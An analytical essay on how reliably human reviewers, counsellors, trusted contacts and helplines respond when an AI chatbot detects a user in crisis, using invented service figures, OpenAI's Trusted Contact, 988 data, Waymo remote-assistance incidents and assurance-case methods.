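An estimate that only broadly correlates with reality can show that the night shift is weaker than the day shift, but not whether counsellors miss 5% or 10% of alerts. Refineries accept this limitation because serious alarms are rare, but the invented service has 26,000 accepted offers a year and can count how many lead to a counsellor answering.

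### Reading everything or reading only the flags

How much a human reviewer adds to reliability also depends on what the reviewer sees. Suppose the classifier misses 1 crisis case in 100 and the reviewer misses 1 in 10. If the reviewer reads every conversation without knowing the classifier's result, and the reviewer's misses are independent of the classifier's, both miss the same case 1 time in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1). Both would miss 78 of the invented service's 78,000 crisis cases a year.

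In most services the reviewer sees only what the software has flagged. A case then gets through only if the classifier flags it and the reviewer agrees:

0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891

The classifier and reviewer together now miss 10.9% of crisis cases, or about 8,500 a year, while the classifier alone would have missed 780. In return, if reviewers correctly dismissed nine in ten of the roughly 520,000 false alarms a year, only about 52,000 would be left. That may be a good trade when acting on a false alarm does harm, for example by sending the police to someone's home, but it is a bad one when acting means showing a helpline number.

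A company could accurately describe either arrangement as "human review". The first is also very expensive. At two minutes for each user's conversations, reading everything would take about 33,000 hours a week, or more than 800 full-time readers. Users might also object to having their conversations read.

The operator can avoid much of the problem by not making users wait for a reviewer. In the invented service, a flagged user is immediately given a helpline number and offered a counsellor, without anyone having to approve it. But a user whose crisis the classifier misses never gets that offer. A button for reaching a counsellor would give that user a second route, as the permanent helpline link does.

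### When the person and the software miss the same case

The figure of 1 in 1,000 assumes independence, and an ambiguous message can easily mislead a reader as well as a classifier. Suppose that in 20% of the classifier's misses, the reviewer misses the case for the same reason, and in the other 80% still misses 1 in 10:

0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.0028

That is 218 cases a year, nearly three times the independent figure. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes of their own, the shared cause would leave 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 156 cases. Halving the shared cause to 10% would help slightly more, bringing the total down to 148 without any improvement in the reviewers.

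Nobody knows the true share for a crisis service. THERP has standard formulas for how much one failure raises the chance of the next, and they show how much the result depends on the assumption. Here N is the reviewer's ordinary miss rate of 0.1, and the yearly totals are for the invented service.

| Dependence | Chance that the reviewer misses a case the classifier missed | Result | Cases a year that both miss |
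|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 0.10 | 78 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 113 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 178 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 429 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 780 |

In process engineering, Bridges and colleagues do not count on an operator to catch the consequences of their own mistake, because the fatigue or distraction that caused it may still be there. Bridges and Clark extend this rule to the operator's whole workgroup, including the supervisor, because people who work together come to trust one another. A second group counts as a separate safeguard only if it shares no staff with the first group and has an incentive to find the first group's mistakes, and if audits show that it checks independently.

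A crisis service could break all of these rules without noticing. Its counsellors may read a summary written by the same model that misclassified the conversation, or follow the guide that the developers used to train the classifier. If counsellors read the user's own words and form a view before they see the software's classification, they and the software should share fewer causes of error, though ambiguous messages will be no clearer.

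### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

People also tend to accept a computer's answer even when they have the evidence to reject it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% with correct suggestions to about 45% with wrong ones.

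Laws and policies often rely on human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. It seems fair to require the same of a crisis service.

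In one incident involving a driverless car, a human response made things worse. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives American accident investigators' preliminary findings on the incident, which happened in Austin, Texas, that January. A driverless Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

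Here the software deferred to a person, which is the reverse of automation bias. The weakness is similar, because neither the software nor the person corrected the other. All seven driverless-car companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) had given assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

People do help in other cases. After a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries, a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to another NTSB report. Bridges and colleagues value operators because they can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, which simple automatic trips can't do. Two incidents can't show whether remote workers do more good than harm. Figures on how often they step in might, but every company Markey's office asked refused to provide them.

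People who hear many false alarms begin to respond more slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. If the invented service sent every flag to a counsellor, about 87% of the alerts would be false. Bridges and Clark estimate that a badly managed workload can increase errors up to tenfold.

A more sensitive classifier can make the whole service less reliable if its extra false alarms cause alarm fatigue. Suppose engineers adjust the invented classifier to catch 99.5% of crisis cases instead of 99%, but it then raises twice as many false alarms. If the extra work pushes the reviewers' miss rate from 10% to 15%, the share of crisis cases caught by both the classifier and the reviewers falls from 89.1% to 84.6% (0.995 × 0.85), even though a test of the classifier alone would show an improvement.

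### Telecare: an answer within a minute

British telecare services have measured human response for years. A typical user is an older person who wears a pendant with an alarm button. Pressing it connects them to a monitoring centre, where staff talk to them and call a relative or the emergency services if necessary. The TEC Services Association, the industry's trade body, has a long-standing benchmark of answering 97.5% of alarm calls within 60 seconds and 99% within 180 seconds.

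These figures give a rate, a time limit and an event that a phone system can log. They also allow for failure, since 1 call in 40 can wait more than a minute. But they count only the calls that arrive, so a pendant that fails to connect has no effect on the centre's recorded answer times.

That gap has become urgent because the telecoms industry is replacing analogue phone lines with digital ones. About 2 million people in the UK use telecare, and the UK government's *Telecare National Action Plan* warns that some analogue devices may not work reliably after the change. The industry first planned to finish in 2025 but postponed the date to January 2027 amid concern for people who depend on their alarms.

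In the plan, DHSC and DSIT, the two responsible departments, say that no telecare user should move to a digital line until the phone company, the telecare provider or the customer has confirmed that the user's alarm will work. This limit is also absolute, but it is more useful than "never abandon" because somebody can check before each move that the confirmation has been given. Its weak point is the customer's confirmation, because someone who has worn a pendant for years may sincerely believe that it will work on a line they have never used.

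A test is better evidence of reliability. In a notice on the national campaign, Whixall Parish Council (2025) told residents that phone companies would send an engineer to make the switch and test the alarm in person. They would also give vulnerable customers a free battery to keep the line working in a power cut. The UK government reported that phone companies agreed at a meeting with ministers to begin compulsory moves on a small scale, which limits how many people lose their line if something goes wrong. A crisis service could run a similar test by regularly sending a trial case through the whole product and timing how long a counsellor takes to answer.

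### Remote assistance: the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights there. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays in some cases added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and had the cars pull over.

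City officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more during the backlog, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The county's transportation authority reported that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire (SFCTA, 2026).

Waymo's separate hotline for emergency services became overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). From July 2026, a California law required such hotlines to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

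Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. I think the two are hard to separate, because the software's rule for when to request confirmation determined how much work the staff had. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its service, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Each check may well have made one car safer, but a blackout causes hundreds of cars to request checks at once.

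According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, and a system that treats each car separately may struggle to clear the jam. No one could have predicted any of this from the average response time on ordinary days.

In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* reported about 70 remote workers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. It also reported that a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. Those times don't include how long a car waits in a queue for a worker. Since the blackout, Waymo has given its cars more information about power cuts so that they request help less often, and says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. At a city hearing in March, its representatives couldn't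 say how many people it had added.

### Conditions for claiming credit

A crisis service that wants to rely on its counsellors could start with the requirements process engineers set for control rooms. Bridges and colleagues want training for every operator on every shift, including anyone who might cover for illness or holidays. They also want a guide that covers immediate actions, how to decide whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. In the invented service, a replacement working at four in the morning therefore needs the same preparation as the regular night staff.

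The time limit is harder to transfer. In a plant, engineers can calculate how long a process takes to become dangerous, and Bridges and colleagues usually want the operator's limit to be no more than half of that. No one can calculate how long a person in crisis has. The invented service's 60-minute limit is therefore chosen based on what the service can deliver, and meeting it doesn't show that help came soon enough.

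Drills test whether people can do what the guide asks in the time allowed. Bridges and Clark suggest about one a year for each person who may have to respond. If 29 drills produced no failures, they would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that counsellors fail no more than 10% of the time. One failure would raise the number needed to 46. At one drill per person, a team of 30 could just about complete 29 in a year. Drills are weak evidence if everyone knows they are coming, so the service should rely mainly on its logs of real cases and use drills for what the logs rarely contain, such as a network failure or a sudden rush. Bridges and colleagues also call for an audit of the training and the data after the first year, and typically every five years after that. A chatbot that changes every few months would need audits far more often.

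The service needs a separate plan for surges, because enough staff for average demand may be too few for a surge. In the invented service, about three users an hour accept a counsellor. If each case takes 45 minutes, four counsellors can handle 5.3 an hour. If the number accepting triples to nine an hour for three hours, perhaps after a widely reported death, the queue grows by 3.7 people an hour and reaches 11. Anyone who accepts after the first hour and a half of the surge waits more than 60 minutes, and the queue takes nearly five hours to clear once the surge has ended.

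About 21 people would miss the deadline, including half of those who accepted during the surge. Yet they would make up only 4% of the week's accepted offers, well within the 10% that the service tolerates. Two more counsellors, called in an hour after the surge began, would keep the longest wait to about 43 minutes. The operator therefore needs trained people on call, a queue length at which to call them, and a separate failure rate for the busiest hours. Until the extra counsellors arrive, the chatbot should tell users the actual wait and show them a helpline that can answer sooner.

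## Following a crisis case from detection to a person who responds

The invented service pays its own counsellors, but general-purpose chatbots mostly rely on people outside the company, such as friends, relatives and helpline staff. A crisis case can get lost at any step on the way to one of these people, and the company can't see the last steps.

### The steps in Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that the company began rolling out in May 2026. An adult user names another adult, whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. For an alert to help, six things have to happen:

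1. The user opens the settings and names one contact.
2. The contact receives an invitation explaining the role and accepts it within a week.
3. OpenAI's automated monitoring flags a conversation. ChatGPT then tells the user that the company may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the case and decides whether it may indicate a serious safety concern.
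5. If it does, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text or in the app, and the contact sees it in time.
6. The contact gets in touch with the user.

The Trusted Contact safety function works only if the user acts in advance, a reviewer acts quickly, and the contact acts both before and during the crisis.

According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, a brief message tells the contact that the user may be having a difficult time and encourages them to check in. The contact can open further details, which explain that OpenAI detected a conversation about suicide. OpenAI does not send any of the chat, but it includes a link to expert guidance on talking about suicide.

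Parents of teenagers already had something similar. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* says parents can link their account to a teenager's and may receive alerts about high-risk chats, again without full transcripts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that it might be reasonable to call the authorities if a young person was seriously discussing suicide and the parents couldn't be reached, but the company had not decided whether to do so. Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk* reports that in February 2026 Meta announced Instagram alerts for parents whose teenagers repeatedly search for suicide-related content.

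### A rule, a target and no results

The one firm design rule in OpenAI's announcement is that trained people review every notification before it goes out. This protects contacts from needless alarms. But the rule covers only notifications that OpenAI sends, so the company could follow it perfectly and still fail to alert anyone in most crises.

OpenAI presents the time limit as a target, writing that "we strive to review these safety notifications in under one hour". Unlike the British telecare benchmark, the target doesn't specify what share of cases should meet it. The hour also covers only the review, and a contact who is asleep may not see the message until morning.

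The announcement gives no measured results. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila later told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" of the feature, but she gave no numbers, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 1% or 30% of users have a contact.

In September 2026, NPR checked how ChatGPT tells people about the feature. The reporter, a ChatGPT user, had never received a notice about it, and neither had the reporter's editor or several other users. A producer then created a new account, and the sign-up process didn't mention the feature. When she asked about it in a voice conversation, ChatGPT at first replied that she might be thinking of another app. After a correction, it confirmed that the feature existed and worked only for people who had set it up in advance.

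Raila replied that Trusted Contact isn't available in voice yet, though OpenAI is working on it. In text chats, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. She added that the company is still refining when and how ChatGPT offers the feature, with help from psychologists and researchers, and that it has other safeguards, such as referrals to crisis lines.

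A check of a few people suggests that many users have to find the feature themselves, though it can't establish how many enrol. An offer during a crisis also comes late, because the alert can't work until the contact accepts. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally the feature would be offered to all users before any emergency.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, tried the feature and found the steps simple, although she thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. In focus groups she and her colleagues held earlier in 2026, people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was less sure the feature would help people who have never told anyone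 about their suicidal thoughts. They often believe they are a burden on others, and she doubted that a chatbot could help them overcome that belief. She wants to see research on the feature's impact before she believes it saves lives.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) supports her doubt. It surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental-health problems and had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason for turning to AI, chosen by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so many of the others probably had someone they could have named as a contact but preferred not to tell.

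The participants also ranked six possible replies to a statement of suicidal thoughts. Varadarajan and colleagues converted each ranking into a score, where +3 means that someone ranked all three replies offering crisis resources or a human above the three that continued the conversation. People without suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30, while those with two or more risk markers averaged +0.07. Enrolment may therefore be lowest among the people who most need a contact, and a high overall enrolment rate could hide this.

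### Multiplying the steps

Suppose the hypothetical service copies the feature. All the values in this table are invented, and the last column assumes that the step in each row works perfectly while the other steps stay the same.

| Step | Share that succeeds | Cases left, out of 1,500 a week | Weekly result if this step were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User has named a contact | 10% | 150 | 492 |
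| Contact has accepted | 80% | 120 | 62 |
| System flags the conversation | 90% | 108 | 55 |
| Reviewer approves the alert in time | 95% | 103 | 52 |
| Contact sees the message in time | 60% | 62 | 82 |
| Contact gets in touch | 80% | 49 | 62 |

0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 0.033

The feature leads a contact to get in touch in 3.3% of crisis cases, or about 49 of the 1,500 a week. If every user already had a contact who had accepted, the last four steps would raise this to 41%, or about 616 cases. The operator could truthfully publish either percentage, so a reader needs to know whether it refers to all users in crisis or only those with an accepted contact.

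Each value is conditional on the steps before it. The 90% is the share of crises the system flags among users whose contact has accepted, and the 60% is the share of reviewer-approved messages that contacts see in time. Averages measured in other settings can mislead. If contacts see 60% of ordinary messages within the hour but only 30% of these alerts, because many go out at night, the correct value is 30% and the weekly result falls to about 25. Detection scores from tests can also mislead, because people who name a contact may be more open about their distress than other users, which would make their crises easier to detect.

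Raising a step's success rate from a to b multiplies the result by b/a, so the weakest step has the most room for improvement. A perfect classifier would add only about five or six people a week. Doubling enrolment to 20% would add 49 people a week if new users and their contacts behaved like existing ones, or about 25 if the other steps worked half as well for them.

A second contact could also help, but OpenAI allows only one. In the invented service, a contact who has accepted has a 48% chance of seeing an approved alert and getting in touch (0.60 × 0.80). If every enrolled user with an accepted contact had two who acted independently, at least one would get in touch after 73% of alerts (1 − 0.52²), and the weekly result would rise to about 75. The gain would be smaller if both contacts were asleep when the alert arrived. A second person would also learn something very private about the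 user.

The calculation leaves out the help a user might get from the warning alone. When ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, it also encourages the user to get in touch first. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, where 1 would mean no association). Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable association with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). The survey can't show that the suggestion caused the contact, because people with close friends may be more likely to receive and follow it. But OpenAI could measure the warning's effect by asking users, and the warning might matter more than the alert.

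### How many people the reviews need

The invented service's classifier might catch 95% of crisis cases and wrongly flag 1% of other users. In a week it would flag 1,425 real cases and 9,985 false alarms:

1,500 × 0.95 = 1,425

998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

At ten minutes each, these 11,410 reviews would take about 1,900 hours, enough work for 48 full-time reviewers. Catching 95% of cases instead of 90% would add fewer than three people a week to the 49 whose contacts get in touch with them.

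The operator needs far fewer reviewers if they look only at users with an active contact, who make up 8% of the total. That leaves about 913 flags and 152 hours of work a week. Four people could cover those hours, with roughly one reviewer on duty day and night, but that reviewer would be busy 91% of the time. If flags arrived at random, they would wait an average of 48 minutes to be opened, and many reviews would miss a one-hour target. A second reviewer on every shift would cut the average wait to a minute or two but would double the team to about eight.

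Enrolment is the step most worth improving, but improving it also creates the most work for reviewers. If the operator persuaded everyone to name a contact without hiring more reviewers, the queue would grow all week and hardly any alerts would go out in time.

NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that over a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. Spending ten minutes on each person's case would take more than 4,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's "small team" presumably sees only a small fraction of these users, either because few have a contact or because the system flags only the clearest cases.

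Reviewers also let some false alarms through. If the invented service's reviewers approved 5% of false alarms, about 40 contacts a week would receive a mistaken message, compared with about 108 who would receive a correct one. A friend alarmed by mistake may take the next alert less seriously, and the user may remove that friend as a contact. False alarms can therefore reduce both enrolment and response without changing the classifier's test scores.

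### Whether the helpline answers

Showing a helpline number requires no enrolment and no reviewer, but the user has to contact the helpline and someone has to answer. This last step has the best public data of any in this section.

In the United States, people can call or text 988, or chat through its website, to reach a network of more than 200 independent crisis centers. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, covers about 19.1 million contacts from July 2022 to September 2025.

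| Contact method | Share answered | Average time to answer, by month |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 83% in July 2022, 90% in September 2025 | 31 to 39 seconds |
| Text | 82% to almost 100%, depending on the month | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes |
| Website chat | 70% to 99%, depending on the month | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |

Someone already typing to a chatbot may well prefer to text, and texts had the longest waits. Officials told GAO that the low answer rates for texts and chats in June and July 2024 came from a sudden rise in demand, caused mainly by advertising and technical improvements. Text conversations also take longer, averaging 53 minutes compared with 14 for calls, although some counsellors handle several at once. A popular chatbot sending many more people to 988 by text could cause a similar surge.

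In the newest figures, a caller's chance of reaching a center in their own state varies considerably by state. The state figures in 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) total 499,810 calls. In-state centers answered 86.0% of these, callers disconnected from 9.4% before anyone answered, and the remaining 4.6% went to a national backup. Centers in Washington state answered 93% of calls. Centers in Texas answered 68%, and 19% of calls there ended before anyone answered. The chatbot might give users in both states the same correct number, with quite different results.

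Helplines count a contact as "abandoned" if it disconnects before a counsellor answers. GAO notes that the caller may have changed their mind or a technical fault may have ended the call, though the term implies that the caller is to blame. In July 2026 there were about 47,000 such calls. Some of those people may have called back and got through, but the figures don't show how many.

The average waiting times also leave people out. Timing starts only after the caller has chosen a service from a menu, according to *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees 988, so people who hang up during the menu aren't counted. The average also covers only answered calls, so someone who gives up after five minutes doesn't raise it. A measure such as the share of all callers who reach a person within 60 seconds would give a chatbot operator a better idea of what its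 users will experience.

### How many people use a helpline they are shown

Around 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of the Dutch national suicide prevention helpline. About 70% of them score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline, according to *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024). These people had already found the helpline's website, so not knowing about the helpline can't be the reason.

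More detailed evidence comes from Koko, an app on which users helped one another with stressful situations. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) followed 1,580 users whose posts Koko's software had classified as signs of a possible crisis. When the software was unsure, three trained moderators judged the post and returned an answer in 77 seconds on average. Reviewers can evidently work much faster than ten minutes a case when they have only a short post to read.

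Koko showed everyone in the trial a list of crisis services. It then asked half of them, chosen at random, how likely they were to use one, and 21.8% answered "very likely". Those who gave any other answer could pick their reasons for reluctance from a menu and read a short reply to each. Among these reluctant users, 53% just wanted to chat, 43% didn't want anyone to call the police and 31% felt that their thoughts were too intense. A user worried about the police would read that helplines send emergency services in less than 1% of cases.

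Several hours later, Koko asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 39.8% of the group that saw only the list said yes, compared with 48.9% of the group that also received the questions and replies. But only 41% of all participants answered, and their answers were self-reports. Even if those answers were accurate, the rate for the group that saw only the list could be anywhere from 16% to 76%, depending on how many of the people who didn't answer had used a service. Among people who had told Koko that it had misclassified them and who answered the follow-up, about 41% reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some had denied a real crisis, though some may have counted a quick look at a website as trying a service.

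A second trial, reported in *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023), found a larger effect. It randomly gave social-media users flagged as possibly in crisis either the 988 number or a one-minute online exercise with crisis resources. Of those given the number, 39% reported using the resources they received, compared with 78% of those given the exercise. The exercise also reduced hopelessness more over the next ten minutes. The two groups did not necessarily receive the same resources, so the 78% is not a rate of calling 988. A researcher from Koko took part in both trials, so the company had an interest in the results. Even so, both trials suggest that the way a chatbot presents a helpline can change how many people use it.

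These figures allow a rough calculation for the invented service. Suppose it shows a helpline in 95% of crisis cases (an invented figure), users try it as often as in the first Koko trial, and the helpline answers 90% of them:

0.95 × 0.16 × 0.90 ≈ 0.14

0.95 × 0.398 × 0.90 ≈ 0.34

Between about 205 and 510 of the 1,500 people would reach a counsellor each week. This range is only a guide, because Koko's users were young, the trial took place in 2017, and people who text a helpline face different waits from those who call. Even the lower figure is about four times the 49 for the invented version of Trusted Contact, because the helpline needs no enrolment. Starting from the lower figure, answering every call would reach only about 23 more people, while doubling the share who try the helpline would reach 205 more.

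Reaching a counsellor doesn't guarantee that the person will be safer. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which crisis lines reduced callers' immediate risk, and other research in which few people used a helpline that was shown to them regardless of their situation. People who choose to call may differ from those who need persuading, so users who call because a chatbot nudged them may not get the same benefit.

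### Who could measure each step

| Step | Public evidence | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| User names a contact, who accepts | "Good adoption", without a number | The company, from its own records |
| System flags a real crisis | No rate for Trusted Contact | The company, by auditing conversations that include unflagged ones |
| Reviewer decides within an hour | A target | The company, from its logs |
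| Contact sees the message | None | The company in part, since it can log an opened app notification more easily than a read text |
| Contact gets in touch and helps | None | Someone who asks the user or the contact |
| User tries the helpline | Koko's trials and the Dutch web figures | Researchers; the company sees at most a tap on the number |
| Helpline answers | Monthly 988 figures | The helpline |
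| Person is safer afterwards | Research on callers in general | Researchers who follow people up |

The company could already publish how many users name a contact, how many contacts accept, and how long reviews take, without revealing anything about an individual. But nobody routinely measures whether an alerted contact helped, or whether someone who called a helpline on a chatbot's advice was safer afterwards.

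Privacy is part of the reason, and it limits the safeguard as well as its measurement. A contact who receives no details of the chat can't judge how urgent the situation is. Sharing more might make contacts act sooner, but it could also discourage users from enrolling. Suppose the invented service included the user's last message, and this raised the share of contacts who get in touch from 80% to 95% but cut enrolment from 10% to 8%. The weekly result would fall from 49 to about 47, even though users had given up some privacy.

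Requiring consent has a similar drawback. OpenAI lets contacts remove themselves and lets users remove their contact at any time, even when an alert might matter most. Making the choice permanent would prevent that, but fewer people would probably sign up, and those who did might be less honest with the chatbot. Among the participants surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21% had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have had nobody to watch him if the participant went into hospital.

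Measuring outcomes requires asking people about a crisis after it has passed, and many won't reply. In the first Koko trial, those who didn't answer were slightly more likely to have been at high risk, although the difference could have been due to chance. Because Koko was anonymous, the researchers couldn't tell how old the participants were or find out what happened to them later. Koko's users had accepted terms that allowed research on their posts, but Jaroszewski and colleagues still question how much an app should tell people when it experiments on the help they receive.

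The invented service could fill some of these gaps without reading more conversations. When a user names a contact, well before any crisis, it could ask for permission to follow up. If the contact agrees, it could send occasional test messages at unpredictable hours and record how long the contact takes to confirm them, which would replace the invented 60% with a measured figure. Two days after a real alert, it could ask the contact only whether they had reached the user. It could also arrange a dedicated number or link for the helpline, which could then count how many people the chatbot had sent and how many of them got an answer, without identifying them to the company.

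## Building and challenging the assurance case

Suppose the operator of the invented service has clinicians' scores, response logs and a record of every outage. None of these shows on its own whether the service keeps its limit. An assurance case is a structured way to explain how they fit together, in enough detail for an outsider to challenge the explanation.

### The parts of a case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines three main parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A case also has a context, which gives the version, users and setting that the claim covers, and assumptions, which its writers accept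 without proof. For the invented service, these assumptions include the domain assumptions in W, S ⊢ R.

The idea owes much to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he pointed out that facts support a conclusion only if there is a "warrant", a general reason for moving from one to the other. For example, "counsellors answered 93% of users within an hour" supports "93% of users got help in time" only if an answer within an hour counts as timely. The speaker may also have to defend the warrant, add a qualifier such as "probably" and admit exceptions.

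In the 1990s, engineers at the University of York developed goal structuring notation for drawing the argument in an assurance case as a diagram. Claims become "goals", "strategies" break them into smaller goals, and "solutions" at the bottom refer to the evidence. Separate boxes hold the context and assumptions, so a reviewer can see where the argument depends on something untested.

### A case for the invented service

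The operator splits its top claim into four subclaims. All the figures below are invented and describe adults in the UK who used version 4.2 in English between January and March.

| Subclaim | Evidence that would serve | What the operator has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition: the software flags the crisis case | Clinicians' review of random conversations, flagged or not | 300 crisis cases among 200,000 users; the classifier missed 6 | People who only hint at a crisis |
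| Answer: the replies meet the written rubric | Clinicians' scores for whole conversations | The same 300 cases; 9 fell short | Whether replies that meet the rubric help the user |
| Handover: a counsellor answers within 60 minutes if the user accepts | Logs of every accepted offer | 3,000 accepted offers; 210 users waited longer | What happened after the counsellor's first message |
| Availability: the service is working when the user needs it | Automatic checks from outside the company's network | Checks every minute; 0.5% failed | Users whose own connection failed |

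At two minutes per user, the clinicians' review took more than 6,600 hours, and it still leaves a good deal of uncertainty. The true failure rates could be as high as about 5% for recognition, 6% for answers and 8% for accepted offers, with 98.75% confidence in each limit. A third of users accept a counsellor, so the 8% amounts to about 3% of all crisis cases. The operator allows 1% for outages, twice what the checks found, and treats this limit as equally reliable. The failures may never overlap, so the cautious course is to add them:

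5% + 6% + 3% + 1% = 15%

The confidence level for each limit is high because the chances of error also add up. If each of the four limits has a 1.25% chance of being wrong, there is at most a 5% chance that at least one of them is wrong. The operator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the service handles at least 85% of these cases as specified, meaning that the software flags the case, the replies meet the rubric, and a counsellor answers within 60 minutes if the user accepts one.

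The claim the operator wanted to make was much bigger. This is how it shrinks:

| Top claim | Why the evidence does not support it |
|---|---|
| "The service never abandons a user in crisis." | No amount of testing supports "never", and "abandon" is undefined |
| "The service handles 99% of crisis cases as specified." | The classifier alone may miss 5% |
| "The service handles at least 85% of crisis cases as specified." | Clinicians reviewed only adults in the UK who wrote in English and stated suicidal thoughts, intent or planning explicitly |
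| "The service handles at least 85% of such cases among those adults as specified." | All the figures come from version 4.2 between January and March |
| "Between January and March, version 4.2 handled at least 85% of such cases among those adults as specified (95% confidence)." | The evidence supports this claim if the assumptions hold |

The last version is useful to the operator because each restriction identifies people for whom there is no evidence. The service may be open to teenagers, Polish speakers and people who only hint at their distress, but the case doesn't cover them. The operator can collect the missing evidence, provide other protection or stop offering the service to them.

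The 85% figure could also mislead. Most of these users didn't accept a counsellor, so it could stay fairly high even if the night shift stopped answering altogether. The operator should publish the failure rate for accepted offers alongside it.

A claim about last winter doesn't establish what will happen in April. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how aircraft makers can approach this problem. On the first day, they need enough confidence for only the first few aircraft and the first few months, and they can extend the claim as experience accumulates. The invented service could do the same by first opening a new version to a small share of its users.

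### Three ways to attack it

A defeater is a reason why an argument may fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim may be false, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook because they can exist even when every number in the case is correct. The invented case has at least three of them.

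Clinicians could read only the conversations of users who had agreed to it. The classifier missed 2% of the crisis cases in that group, but it may miss more among people who refused, since they may be more afraid of discovery and write more guardedly. Bloomfield and Rushby give a wartime example of how such a sample can mislead. American bombers came back with more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage (1.73) than in the engines (1.11), but the count covered only aircraft that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that most of those hit in the engines had not returned, so the engines needed the armour, not the fuselage.

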